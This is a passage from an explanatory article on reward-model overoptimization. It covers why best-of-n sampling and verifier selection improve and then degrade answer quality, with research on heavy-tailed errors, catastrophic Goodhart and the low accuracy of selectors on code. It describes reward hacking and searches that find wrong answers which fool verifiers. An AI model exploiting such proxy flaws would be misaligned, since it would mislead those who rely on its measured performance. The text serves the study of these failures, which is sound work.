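Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell further behind the reward model's prediction and then declined. For the most heavily optimized models, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. One of these models had moved 250 nats from its starting point. The researchers' final models, trained against later reward models, had moved 14 and 18 nats. People preferred the smaller final model's summaries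 to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

This shows that the rise and fall isn't just a product of artificial gold models. But this result comes from reinforcement learning, and the human evidence for best-of-n covers a much smaller range. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, with three reward models and with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word and phrase overlap with a reference summary. The learned reward models held up better over the whole range. With ROUGE, quality as judged by labelers peaked earlier and much lower, then fell much faster.

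This is roughly what Gao and colleagues' formula predicts. In the example with β = 0.2, the gold reward changes by only 0.1 standard deviations between n = 64 and n = 2,048. Detecting such a difference would take a very large number of comparisons because human judgements are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

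WebGPT's human judgements of best-of-n stop at n = 64, where quality was still improving. They also provide a test of the gold-model method, because Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to predict human preference. It predicted well for best-of-n up to n = 64, but not for models trained with reinforcement learning. A second reward model therefore seems to be a fair substitute for people under light selection. It is less trustworthy under the heavier optimization where quality declines, which is where researchers rely on it most.

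Later experiments have found the same rise and fall in other settings. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT's task. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues that found the pattern in models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

When answers can be checked, correctness is the true reward, so measuring it avoids both the noise of human judges and the errors of a gold model. Accuracy can still fall as n grows, as it did in Schweisthal and colleagues' math experiment. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) sorts the possible curves of accuracy against n into four types, including one that falls and one that keeps rising. The type depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate among the very highest scores.

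## Why does quality fall for some reward models and keep rising for others?

Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, d(α − βd), describes how quality rises and falls but doesn't explain why. The cause must be the reward model's errors. Whether they make quality fall depends on how common extreme errors are and which answers they affect, so a very noisy reward model can keep improving the selected answers at every n, while one that ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly can make them worse.

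### Independent noise

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. Both are normally distributed, and the error is independent of the true reward, so a bad answer is as likely to get a lucky score as a good one. If an answer scores s points above the average, its true reward exceeds the average, in expectation, by

s · (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

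With equal variances, this is s/2. Half of any lead in the proxy reward is quality and the other half is luck.

Suppose the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The answer chosen by best-of-64 then scores about 3.3 points above average, and its true reward is about 1.7 points above average. At n = 1,000, the score is 4.6 points above average and the true reward is 2.3. A perfect scorer would reach 2.3 with fewer than 60 samples, so the noise wastes most of the computation. But the gain in true reward is always half the gain in proxy reward, so it keeps rising as n grows.

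David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who classified the causes of Goodhart's law in 2018, call this *regressional Goodhart*, after regression to the mean. The proxy overstates the improvement, but more selection still helps. They use *extremal Goodhart* for cases where the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. For example, if longer answers are usually better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to favor length even in answers so long that the extra text no longer helps.

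Gao and colleagues interpreted the gap between their constant α and the slope of the proxy reward as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attributed their other constant, β, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal noise can't make the curve fall. On this reading, β shrank in larger reward models because those models scored unfamiliar answers more accurately. The fit can't confirm this, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that noise with a different distribution could also make the curve fall.

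### The calibration curve

The calibration curve gives a more general way to study the problem, because it requires no assumptions about the errors. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy reward. Since the quantile of the selected answer has density n·u^(n−1), the expected true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

V(n) is a weighted average of the calibration curve. As n grows, the weight moves towards the right-hand end of the curve, and V(n) approaches the curve's height there.

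In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues use this identity to work out what one more sample is worth:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

A new sample changes the selected answer only if it scores higher than the current best. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n samples all score below quantile u and the next one scores above it, which moves the selected answer from below u to above it. This probability is largest at u = n/(n+1). For the 65th sample, n = 64 and the peak is near the 98.5th percentile, so the sample's value depends mostly on whether the calibration curve is rising or falling there.

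Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than the calibration curve Q. If Q never falls, more samples never hurt on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the highest rewards, V(n) also has a single peak, at some finite n. That peak can be at n = 1, in which case selection hurts from the start. If Q dips and then recovers, V(n) may not dip at all.

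The defect can be small. For example, suppose an answer's true reward equals its quantile, so an answer at the 70th percentile is worth 0.7, except that answers in the top 0.1% are worth nothing.

| n | True reward without the defect | True reward with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

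This reward model orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Its defect barely lowers the true reward at n = 10 but removes nearly two thirds of it at n = 1,000. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ has its full effect only once n is well above 1/δ, but quality can peak earlier. Here it peaks at n = 31, because by then each extra sample adds so little that a small chance of hitting the defect outweighs the gain.

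### How common are extreme errors?

Gui and colleagues return to independent errors but drop the assumption that they are normally distributed. They also assume that the true reward has an upper limit, as correctness does. An extremely high score must then come mostly from error, and the effect of selecting for it depends on whether it still gives any information about quality.

Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the other half are incorrect, with a true reward of 0. An answer that scores 5 is either correct with an error of 4 or incorrect with an error of 5. The odds that it is correct therefore depend on how much more likely an error of 4 is than an error of 5. The table shows the result for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The tails of a Laplace distribution fall off exponentially, while those of a Student-t distribution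 fall off as a power of the error. A Student-t distribution with fewer degrees of freedom has heavier tails.

| Proxy reward | Correct, normal error | Correct, Laplace error | Correct, Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra point of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence that the answer is correct. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times less likely, and scores above 1 add no further evidence. With Student-t errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an answer with an extreme score is no more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

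Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n follows the same pattern as n grows. With normal errors, the expected true reward keeps rising towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the base policy's average, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to that average. So if the errors are heavy-tailed and selection helps at some n, there is a finite n that works best. For Student-t errors and a 50% base rate, this n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. The size of the errors hardly changes the best n and mostly affects how high the expected true reward is at that n.

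Whether quality can fall depends on whether the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors are log-concave, so quality can't fall with them, whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any independent error that isn't log-concave, there are two levels of true reward for which the calibration curve falls somewhere. Even if a reward model has normal errors on 99.99% of answers, heavy-tailed errors on the rest eventually account for nearly all of the highest scores, and quality falls back to the base average.

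El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had found much the same cases for a selector that keeps the top fraction of candidates. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further selection is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. They also explain why a power-law error can make score and quality negatively correlated among the top candidates. When such an error exceeds a high threshold, the excess is proportional to the threshold. Worse candidates need larger errors to reach the top group, so they exceed the cutoff by more and tend to have the highest scores in the group.

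If the true reward has no upper limit and both it and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true reward does, the highest scores belong to exceptionally good candidates, and the correlation between score and quality approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. Heavy-tailed errors therefore do harm only when very large errors are more common than exceptionally good answers.

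Gui and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data. They combined three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. In the main tests, which used a bounded true reward, quality rose all the way to n = 512 with normal errors and never clearly fell with Laplace errors. With Student-t errors with up to six degrees of freedom, quality fell at every level of correlation, but later and less steeply when the correlation was higher.

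With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512. The theorem implies that quality must eventually return to the base average, but this happens so slowly that it would take a far larger n than any tested. A mathematically heavy tail may therefore have no practical effect.

### When bad answers have larger errors

The errors discussed so far are independent of answer quality. With such errors, a better answer is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, because its score distribution is higher. Best-of-n is therefore at least as good on average as a single random answer, for any n. If selection does worse than random over many prompts, the errors must depend on answer quality.

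Quality can fall even when every error is normal and averages zero, if the variance of the errors depends on the true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, best-of-n converges on answers at the level of true reward where the errors have the largest variance, even if those are the worst answers. This happens because the log of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from its mean, divided by the variance. At an extreme score s, a difference in variance therefore changes the log density by an amount proportional to s², while a difference in true reward changes it by an amount proportional only to s.

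The true reward kept rising up to n = 512 in all six simulations where the reward model's errors grew with answer quality. It fell clearly in four of the six simulations where the errors were largest for bad answers. The largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations of the true reward, which left best-of-n worse than random selection. In one of these four simulations, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

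El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case, in which the expected true reward falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The errors have heavier tails for worse candidates, but they average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so checking only their mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

When answers are either right or wrong, one can skip the error model and compare the scores of correct and incorrect answers directly, as Taro Yano, Yoichi Ishibashi and Masafumi Oyamada do in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer among the n samples beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the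 time. For large n, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. Combining the small-n and large-n conditions gives four phases.

| Chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | Group that dominates the highest scores | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Below 50% | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Above 50% | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards zero |
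| Below 50% | Incorrect | Falls throughout |

Suppose the scores in each group are normal, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate when the balance changes. The highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), and the two groups' maxima are equal when

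n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

The crossover n* depends strongly on σw, the spread of the incorrect scores. With a mean gap of 1 and σc = 1, reducing σw from 1.5 to 1.25 raises n* from about 7 to about 3,000. With σw = 1.5 and half of all answers correct, an answer scoring 2 points above the incorrect group's mean is correct 69% of the time, but one scoring 6 points above it is correct less than 2% of the time.

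Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale rather than the exact best n. The two agreed well in their simulations, but they can also be far apart. If half of the answers are correct, accuracy peaks at about n = 5 when σw = 1.5, which is close to n*. When σw = 1.25, it peaks at about n = 30, a hundredth of n*, and falls from about 74% there to about 63% by n = 3,000. The peak can come well before n* because the calibration curve turns down once the advantage of correct answers starts to shrink, long before incorrect answers take over.

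Even when correct answers dominate the top scores, accuracy improves slowly. With a perfect selector, the failure rate after n samples is the chance that every sample is wrong, which shrinks exponentially with n. When both groups have normal scores with the same spread, Yano and colleagues find that it shrinks roughly as

exp(−((μc − μw)/σ) · √(2 log n))

This rate is slower than any power of n. Gui and colleagues derive the same rate from their error model, where a constant normal error produces two groups of this kind.

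Both theories also imply that the heaviest tail matters most at extreme scores, followed by the largest spread and then the highest mean.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage in reinforcement learning, where developers often rely on a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

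The proof uses a policy that makes extreme scores very slightly more likely. Suppose the scores have a heavy tail, where the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. The base policy then gives a score above a million with a probability of 10^−18. A policy that raises this to 1 in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the base policy increases the average score by about 15 points. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats, because it behaves differently so rarely. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), using the same method to gain 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is. The divergence is negligible with the heavy tail because the base policy already produces extreme scores far more often than it would with an exponential tail.

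If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can hardly have a higher true reward than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward stays at the base policy's average. They caution that these are only one family of policies with high proxy reward, and that training might find others that also improve the true reward.

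A similar theorem holds for selection, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold instead of adding a KL penalty. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward returns to the base average if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed. If the errors have tails thinner than exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit.

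Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

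Random sampling provides little information about very rare outputs, so the researchers also used an adversarial search, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. They found no extreme scores. The highest-scoring text was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

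This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't an immediate danger for these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A real model can also produce only finitely many texts of limited length, so strictly speaking its scores can't be heavy-tailed. The terms "heavy-tailed" and "light-tailed" are useful only for describing scores within the range that an optimizer can reach.

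### Why best-of-n is less exposed

The policy in the example above made some answers 10^13 times as likely. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely, so if the average proxy reward under the base policy is finite, it is also finite under best-of-n for every n.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive a more precise limit. They assume that the chance of a score at least t points from zero is at most

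2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ)

where K sets the scale and θ describes the tail. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails θ = 1 and heavy tails θ below 1. The increase in expected proxy reward from best-of-n is then at most of order

(log n)^(1/θ)

Going from 64 samples to 4,096 doubles log n. The limit on the proxy reward grows by a factor of about 1.4 if θ = 2 and by a factor of 4 if θ = 0.5. Heavier tails allow faster growth, but n still limits it.

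The proof replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. For best-of-n, this divergence never exceeds log n. Zhang and colleagues also show that KL divergence is too weak to limit the average score. Their example is a selector that returns the highest of n scores in a fraction c/log n of cases and otherwise picks one at random. The information-theoretic counterpart of its KL divergence stays bounded as n grows, but if θ is below 1, its average score grows without limit because the highest scores are so large, even though it rarely selects them.

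Their conclusion that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart is true of the proxy reward, but their theorem places no lower limit on the true reward. A modest increase in proxy reward can consist entirely of error. The assumption also excludes power-law tails, such as those of the Student-t distribution, for which the highest of n scores grows as a power of n.

### Where the results seem to conflict

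Zhang and colleagues find that best-of-n keeps the proxy reward under control under heavy tails, while Gui and colleagues find that heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel its entire gain in true reward. Both can be right. With independent heavy-tailed errors and a bounded true reward, best-of-n doesn't produce the unlimited proxy scores that a KL-penalized policy can reach, but at a large enough n, its answers are still no better on average than the base policy's.

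Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, but Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which light-tailed errors can't cause if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because high-error answers have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The later results make dependence more plausible, since they show that a difference in spread between good and bad answers is enough to make quality fall, even when all scores are normally distributed. In the real scores that Yano and colleagues examined, incorrect answers often had the larger variance.

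For the same reason, the shape of the overall score distribution isn't enough to predict how best-of-n will perform. Selection keeps working if a heavy tail comes from correct answers, as Yano and colleagues point out, but accuracy eventually falls towards zero if it comes from incorrect ones. The theorem about independent errors describes an intermediate case, in which both groups have the same tail and an extreme score therefore doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

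Two results disagree about what happens when the true reward is bounded and the errors are log-normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed a curve that rose, fell and rose again to a higher level, though they warned that their numbers might be unreliable. But log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, so Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that the average true reward must eventually return to the base level and that any second rise is temporary.

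## What happens when the selector judges answers as right or wrong?

In mathematics and programming, researchers can check whether each answer is correct. This lets them separate two ways in which best-of-n can fail: the samples may contain no correct answer, or the selector may return a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = coverage × (chance of selecting a correct answer when the samples include one)

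Coverage never falls as n grows, because an extra sample can't remove a correct answer from the pool, but the chance of selecting a correct answer can fall. Most extra samples for a hard problem are wrong, and any of them could outscore the correct ones.

### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI saw accuracy fall in this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

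With six billion parameters in each model, best-of-100 with this verifier slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

When the researchers then varied the number of solutions, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions, or about 5 nats, and fell beyond that. They suggest that larger searches eventually find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier." The training labels may have contributed, since a solution with flawed reasoning was labeled correct if it reached the right number. The verifier may also have relied on fairly coarse cues. A small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier with a small generator, which would be surprising if the verifier were checking the reasoning closely.

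Accuracy improved further when several top-ranked solutions voted on the final answer, which keeps one overrated solution from deciding the result alone. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200 samples.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the generator for longer kept improving its single best guess (n = 1) but reduced its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses. Coverage fell because the model became overconfident and its solutions less varied, so they stopped after two passes through the training data.

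### Coverage with up to 10,000 samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage at much larger budgets in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of math word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contest problems. They made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software benchmark.

| Model and task | Coverage with one sample | Coverage at the largest budget |
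|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia 160M, MATH word problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

For most models and tasks, coverage c after k samples roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are fitted constants, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%.

Selection didn't keep up as the number of samples grew. Brown and colleagues used majority voting and reward models to choose among samples from Llama 3 8B Instruct on MATH, where no program checks the answers at test time. The table shows the method that gained most from the extra samples.

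| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy after selection | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Gap | 42 points | 57 points |
| Chance of selecting correctly when a correct answer is present | 49% | 42% |

Drawing a hundred times as many samples solved about one more of the 128 test problems. Coverage rose because the model occasionally produced correct answers to problems it nearly always got wrong, but the selectors rarely picked those answers.

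The gap somewhat overstates what a better selector could achieve. On MATH, a sample counts towards coverage if its final answer is right, even when its reasoning is wrong. Among 10,000 samples, some of the right answers are probably lucky guesses, which a verifier that checks the reasoning would reject.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose 20% of samples give the right answer, 30% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered across other answers. Ten samples include the right answer 89% of the time, but with enough samples the vote almost always goes to that wrong answer.

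Weighting votes by a reward model's scores can change the winner. Suppose 20% of samples give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer. If the right samples score 0.6 on average and the wrong ones score 0.3, the weighted totals are 0.12 and 0.09, and the right answer wins. *Inference Scaling Laws* shows that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than plain voting if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Accuracy still levels off, because more samples only make the totals more precise.

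### Tests that pass wrong programs

Programs seem easier to select, because a developer can run tests on every sample. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

These figures assume that the developer can select programs with the benchmark's own grading tests, and that every program that passes is correct. A proof checker comes close to meeting the second condition for formal proofs. Unit tests often don't, because they cover only some cases.

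In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine what happens when some wrong answers pass. Suppose each sample is correct with probability 0.1 and wrong but passing with probability 0.05. The tests reject the other 85%. A program that keeps drawing until an answer passes will return a correct one with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05) = 2/3

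Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one answer passes. But a passing answer is equally likely to be correct however many were rejected before it, because each sample is independent of the earlier ones.

| n | Coverage | Accuracy with these tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 67% |

Drawing all n samples and picking at random among those that pass gives the same accuracy as returning the first sample that passes. A pass/fail test can't rank the passing answers, so accuracy on any one problem levels off as n grows and doesn't decline. Accuracy can decline only if the verifier gives graded scores and scores wrong answers above correct ones.

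The accuracy ceiling is lower for weaker models. If 2% of a model's answers are correct and 5% are wrong but pass the tests, resampling can raise its accuracy to at most 29%. A stronger model that is right on 40% of first attempts beats it however many samples the weaker model draws. Wrong answers that pass the tests limit how far resampling can make up for a weaker model.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

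Stroebl and colleagues also consider the harm from wrong answers. If no program passes, the developer at least knows that the problem is unsolved, whereas a faulty program that passes may end up in use.

With only one kind of problem, every passing answer has the same chance of being correct, so this penalty can determine whether sampling is worthwhile but doesn't favor any particular budget. This changes when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 5% of samples on every problem. Half the problems are easy, with 50% of samples correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and returning nothing scores zero.

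| n | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 5.0% | 69.5% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 45.4% | 13.5% | 41.1% | 0.319 |
| 10 | 49.3% | 23.8% | 26.9% | 0.255 |
| 50 | 53.4% | 44.3% | 2.3% | 0.091 |

Accuracy keeps rising with more samples, but the average score peaks at four, even with no penalty for extra samples. By then the program has found a passing answer to nearly all the easy problems. Most later passes come from hard problems, where five out of six passing answers are wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show the drop in score because it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer.

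### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Two papers from 2026 tested learned reward models on answers whose correctness is known. Gui and colleagues, whose theory of the calibration curve is described above, found few failures. They used a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four chat models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The dataset covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instructions with checkable requirements, and MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks.

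The researchers tested 13 reward models on five tasks, giving 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32 answers. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
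| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Only Eurus-7B met the paper's strict test for a downturn, which requires accuracy to rise first and then fall by a statistically reliable amount. The test leaves out the worst cases, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, where accuracy was highest with a single sample and selection lowered it from the start.

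All six reward models were also close to chance, or below it, at ranking programs on this task. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have exposed their failures, unlike those of the hypothetical reward model above, which ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly and fails only at the top. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations would benefit from a smaller budget, rank accuracy worked about as well as their own measure of the top scores.

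The wrong programs with the highest scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to include a description of the function and to come with an explanation outside the code. These correlations don't show why the reward models scored these programs highly.

The outcome also depended on which model wrote the programs. On MBPP+, Eurus-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also improved accuracy on some models' programs and reduced it on others'. A budget that is safe for one base policy may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

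### The same answers in a different format

Gui and colleagues also tested larger budgets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and to each GSM8K test question. Four reward models scored the answers, first with the question included and then with the answer alone. None of the curves fell by a statistically reliable amount up to n = 256 when the question was included.

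The only clear failure was the Tulu 3 8B reward model on MATH when it was given only the answer. The researchers then tried two more formats, one that replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" and one that replaced it with a question from a different problem.

| What the Tulu reward model saw | Rank accuracy | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
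| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 point (not significant) |

The missing question doesn't explain the failure, because selection worked almost normally when the placeholder replaced it. The answer-only format also moved the answer into the user's message, and this unfamiliar layout probably explains at least part of the failure. A preference for longer answers wasn't the cause, because the top-scoring answers in that format were shorter than the others. They were also less likely to mark a final answer.

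Every format used the same answers, so the base policy and its coverage were identical. Changing only how a program presented those answers to the reward model moved the best budget from 64 samples to 4.

### The 10,000 answers scored again

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada reached a more worrying conclusion. They used six newer reward models to score the answers that Brown and colleagues had published, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They then simulated best-of-n by drawing repeatedly from each pair's answers.

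Yano and colleagues report detailed score statistics for six reward models on three combinations of model and task, all in mathematics. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, but incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both patterns held on about 71% of individual problems. If the scores on such a problem are normally distributed, accuracy must eventually fall towards zero as n grows.

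Average accuracy over all problems still kept rising up to n = 8,192 with the four reward models in the table below. Yano and colleagues also report results for the problems where they found reward hacking, which they define as accuracy that rises at first but eventually falls.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Problems with reward hacking, n = 32 | Problems with reward hacking, n = 8,192 |
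|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Using 256 times as many samples raised overall accuracy by 3 to 6 points, but accuracy on the problems with reward hacking fell by 7 to 13 points. A rising average can therefore hide problems on which selection is lowering accuracy.

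These problems were chosen because they went wrong, so the steepness of that fall should be treated with some caution. A sample of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 also usually includes the pool's highest-scoring answer, so that one answer largely decides the result for each problem at that budget. If it is wrong, accuracy on that problem appears to collapse, even though a fresh pool might have had a correct answer at the top.

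### Are failures rare or frequent?

The two papers count different things. Gui and colleagues count combinations of a task and a reward model in which the top answers are worse than average. Yano and colleagues' 71% is the share of individual problems that meet a condition for eventual decline, which may happen only at a very large search budget.

Their crossover formula estimates the n at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one. With the reported averages, the formula puts the crossover at about n = 4 for the RAMO reward model on Llama 3's MATH answers. For the Skywork 8B reward model based on Qwen3, the crossover is at roughly n = 100 on Llama 3's GSM8K answers but above n = 10^80 on Pythia 12B's MATH answers. Incorrect answers have the larger variance in all three cases, but in the last case the difference has no practical effect. These estimates are rough because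 the formula assumes normally distributed scores and is applied here to averages over many problems.

Variance also includes very low scores, which best-of-n ignores. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side, so some of their extra variance comes from answers that the reward model correctly rated as terrible. The normal distribution was also often a poor fit. For the same Skywork model on Pythia's MATH answers, the normal distribution passed a statistical test for only about 9% of the distributions of incorrect scores, compared with 41% for a skewed normal distribution.

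So the large variance of incorrect answers is a reason to test bigger budgets, but weak evidence that accuracy will fall at any particular one. The low failure count in Gui and colleagues' data is also weak evidence that accuracy will hold at bigger budgets, because a set of 32 samples has only about a 3% chance of containing an answer from the top 0.1% of the ranking. A defect confined to that range could therefore change accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The chance rises to 23% at n = 256 and nearly 100% at n = 8,192.

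The reward models and base policies differ too. Most of the failures on MBPP+ involved reward models that ranked programs worse than chance, while Yano and colleagues chose theirs from the top performers on a recent benchmark. Better reward models may also explain why average accuracy in their study was still rising at 8,192 samples, whereas performance with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked at 400, though the two studies also used a different mix of problems and models.

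The results suggest that a reward model that ranks answers well on a task rarely lowers average accuracy within a few dozen samples, and often doesn't within thousands. The evidence is stronger for mathematics than for code. All six failures in the dataset of 32 answers were in code, and the detailed score statistics from the pools of 10,000 cover only mathematics.

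## Why can verifier-guided step-by-step search get worse with a larger budget?

Best-of-n uses the verifier once, on finished answers, so if a solution goes wrong in its second line, the base policy still writes all the rest. A step-by-step search avoids some of this wasted computation by scoring partial solutions and dropping the weak ones early. It can find answers that best-of-n would almost never draw, but it also adds many more points at which a verifier error can eliminate a correct solution.

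### How the search runs

The most common method is *beam search*. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a typical version:

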